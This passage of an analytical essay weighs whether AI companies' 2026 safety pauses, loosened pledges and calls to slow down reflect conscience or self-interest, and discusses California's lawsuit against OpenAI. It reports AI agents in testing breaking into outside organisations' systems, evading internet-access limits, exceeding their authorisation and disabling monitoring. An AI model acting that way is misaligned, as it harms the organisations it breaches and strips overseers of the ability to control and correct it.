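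All seven founders and many employees would lose money if a delay lowered the share price. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, an average of about $44 million each, though the holdings must be very uneven. A 5 percent fall would cost them an average of more than $2 million each on paper. Each founder has a stake worth over $20 billion and would lose at least $1 billion. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth to charity, which reduces the personal loss to about $200 million. But founders who expect their donations to do a great deal of good also have an unselfish reason to protect the share price.

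The same problem affects a fund that will receive 5 percent of Anthropic's shares for public causes. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026). The gift is large, but other rich people could support the same causes, while only Anthropic can delay an Anthropic model. The gift also grows faster when the company does.

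The structure protects much more strongly against outside investors. No bidder can buy a majority of the votes, which blocks the usual route for amoral drift, and selling more Class A shares doesn't dilute the founders' majority. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that once most of the founders have gone and their Class F share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. Friedman's complaint about spending other people's money is also weak here. The company warned buyers in its prospectus that it might make decisions that conflict with its financial interests, so the price they paid already allowed for that.

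Investors who cannot outvote the founders can still refuse to give them more money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its funds before the share sale at $131 billion. Anthropic raised another $107 billion in November, so it still needs more than $560 billion from customers or new investors over the coming years. With commitments that large, it cannot withstand many long delays, regardless of who elects its directors.

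### How to tell the motives apart

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) also reports that, according to experts, Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure that benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some costly choices. Each choice could come from conscience, but also from fear of lawsuits, bad publicity or new laws. These motives usually occur together and only sometimes lead to different conduct.

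| Motive | What an outsider would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Liability | The company stops work that injures people who can identify it and sue, but does little about harms that nobody could trace to it |
| Reputation | Restraint follows news coverage, comes with an announcement, and ends when attention moves elsewhere |
| Fear of regulation | Restraint appears while lawmakers are deciding, and the company resists a binding version of it |
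| Conscience | Restraint begins before outsiders know of the danger, lasts after they lose interest, and the company supports a law that would hold it to the same standard |

### Promises that both companies loosened

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

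In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the rewritten policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor and Transformer reported at the time. The company promised instead to publish safety plans and risk reports.

A public-spirited company could have made either change, because pausing alone prevents less harm when a rival releases a similar model anyway. A company that cared only about profit would offer the same explanation, since giving it requires no sacrifice. Each company also judges for itself whether the condition applies. OpenAI assesses its rivals' safeguards and Anthropic assesses its own lead, and each would find it convenient to conclude that competitors are close behind and careless.

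Their later conduct can show which of the two readings is right. A company that dropped the pledge only because restraint is futile when rivals carry on should still pause when it has a lead, and should support a law that makes everyone pause. Anthropic's support for California's safety law and its donation to a group that favours regulation fit that reading, although both also help it against less careful competitors. OpenAI's record on legislation is more mixed, but its requirement to announce any adjustment is the better safeguard because it gives outsiders something to check.

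Neither change looks like an attempt to please the public. Anthropic had built much of its reputation on caution, and it gave up its clearest promise knowing that journalists would notice. Concern for its reputation evidently wasn't enough to make the company keep the pledge once it thought that doing so might mean falling behind.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. On August 18 OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training for several weeks.

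Liability and reputation could explain all of this. The victims were identifiable organisations with lawyers, the break-ins were in the news, and another one in the same month would have been far more damaging than the first. The pauses were also short. Still, even a few weeks of training is valuable in a race with close competitors, and OpenAI's pause covered more than the hacking tests in which its agents had escaped. A company that wanted only to limit bad press might have stopped the tests and continued training.

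In late September, after an agent in training had evaded limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced another pause, this one open-ended. It said it would stop all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. It would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press. At about the same time, it shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

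Of anything either company has done, OpenAI's decision to shelve the model looks most like a sacrifice of profit. The test results were private, so OpenAI could have released the model without customers knowing about them. Anthropic launched a new model that month, and Google announced one two days after the report. OpenAI therefore held back alone, which owners will find hardest to justify under Hart and Zingales's rule.

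But there were selfish reasons too. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and a business customer whose files it deletes will want compensation. California's attorney general had also announced an investigation in September (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). If managers had seen those results and released the model anyway, a plaintiff's lawyer could have used the results as evidence against the company.

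It would help to know who made the decision. If the foundation's safety committee halted the release over managers' objections, that would be the first sign that the structure agreed in 2025 can restrain the company. If managers shelved the model themselves, the structure may have had nothing to do with it. It would also help to see how long OpenAI waits to release the model, especially if a competitor releases one with similar faults and suffers no penalty.

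### Asking everyone to slow down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called it "reckless" to build AI too fast but argued that refusing to build it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He proposed letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking international cooperation. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. At a *New York Times* conference that autumn, he described the rivalry between developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called for more caution.

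A company risks very little by calling for everyone to slow down. If the others refuse, nothing changes, and if they agree, no company loses its place. A shared slowdown could even be profitable, because companies could spend less on computing power, and agreements between rivals to hold back are suspect under competition law for that reason. Models of AI races also suggest that a common rule would reduce danger far more than one company's restraint. The calls are therefore equally consistent with conscience and with a wish to spend less on staying ahead.

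What each company will do alone is more informative. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as committing it to the evaluators but not to slowing down unless the rest of the industry does, and he thinks it plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The prospectus also claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed in using AI to improve AI. On the day of the share sale, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required, whether or not the rest of the industry slowed down. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so companies word these documents carefully, and the conditional version is probably the safer guide to what Anthropic will do. Accepting the evaluators is a modest but real concession, since they may find things the company would prefer to keep private.

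Altman also said in September that OpenAI had delayed its plans to sell shares to the public. The delay spares the company some pressure from new shareholders, but it may have had more to do with investigations and lawsuits that OpenAI would have to disclose in a prospectus.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls. He blamed the summer's main break-in on a company culture that put growth and rapid model development ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and that the company broke the state's law against unfair, unlawful or deceptive business practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has published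 detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The complaint says OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a negligible sum for either. A court could count violations very differently, such as by the number of people a false statement reached. Even so, OpenAI has more reason to fear the order and the loss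 of profits than the penalties.

The deception claim affects every company that has made safety promises. Bonta argues that OpenAI told the public its testing was secure when it was not. If he wins, a company could be liable for breaking a promise it advertised, even if no law required it to make that promise. Companies would then have a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones.

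They might also disclose less. The 80 incidents came from OpenAI's own reports to the attorney general's office, and the complaint quotes the company's published findings about agents disabling its monitoring. A rival that looked less hard for such incidents, or kept quiet about them, would have given the state less to use. The laws requiring developers to report serious incidents reduce this advantage, but only for incidents a company has noticed.

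The suit may produce better evidence of motive than anything either company has said. The public learned what DuPont's managers expected in 1984 because courts made the company hand over its files. If this case reaches the same stage, the state's lawyers can ask for any memos in which OpenAI's managers discussed what a pause would cost, what they feared would happen without one, and whether anyone proposed stopping before the break-in became public.
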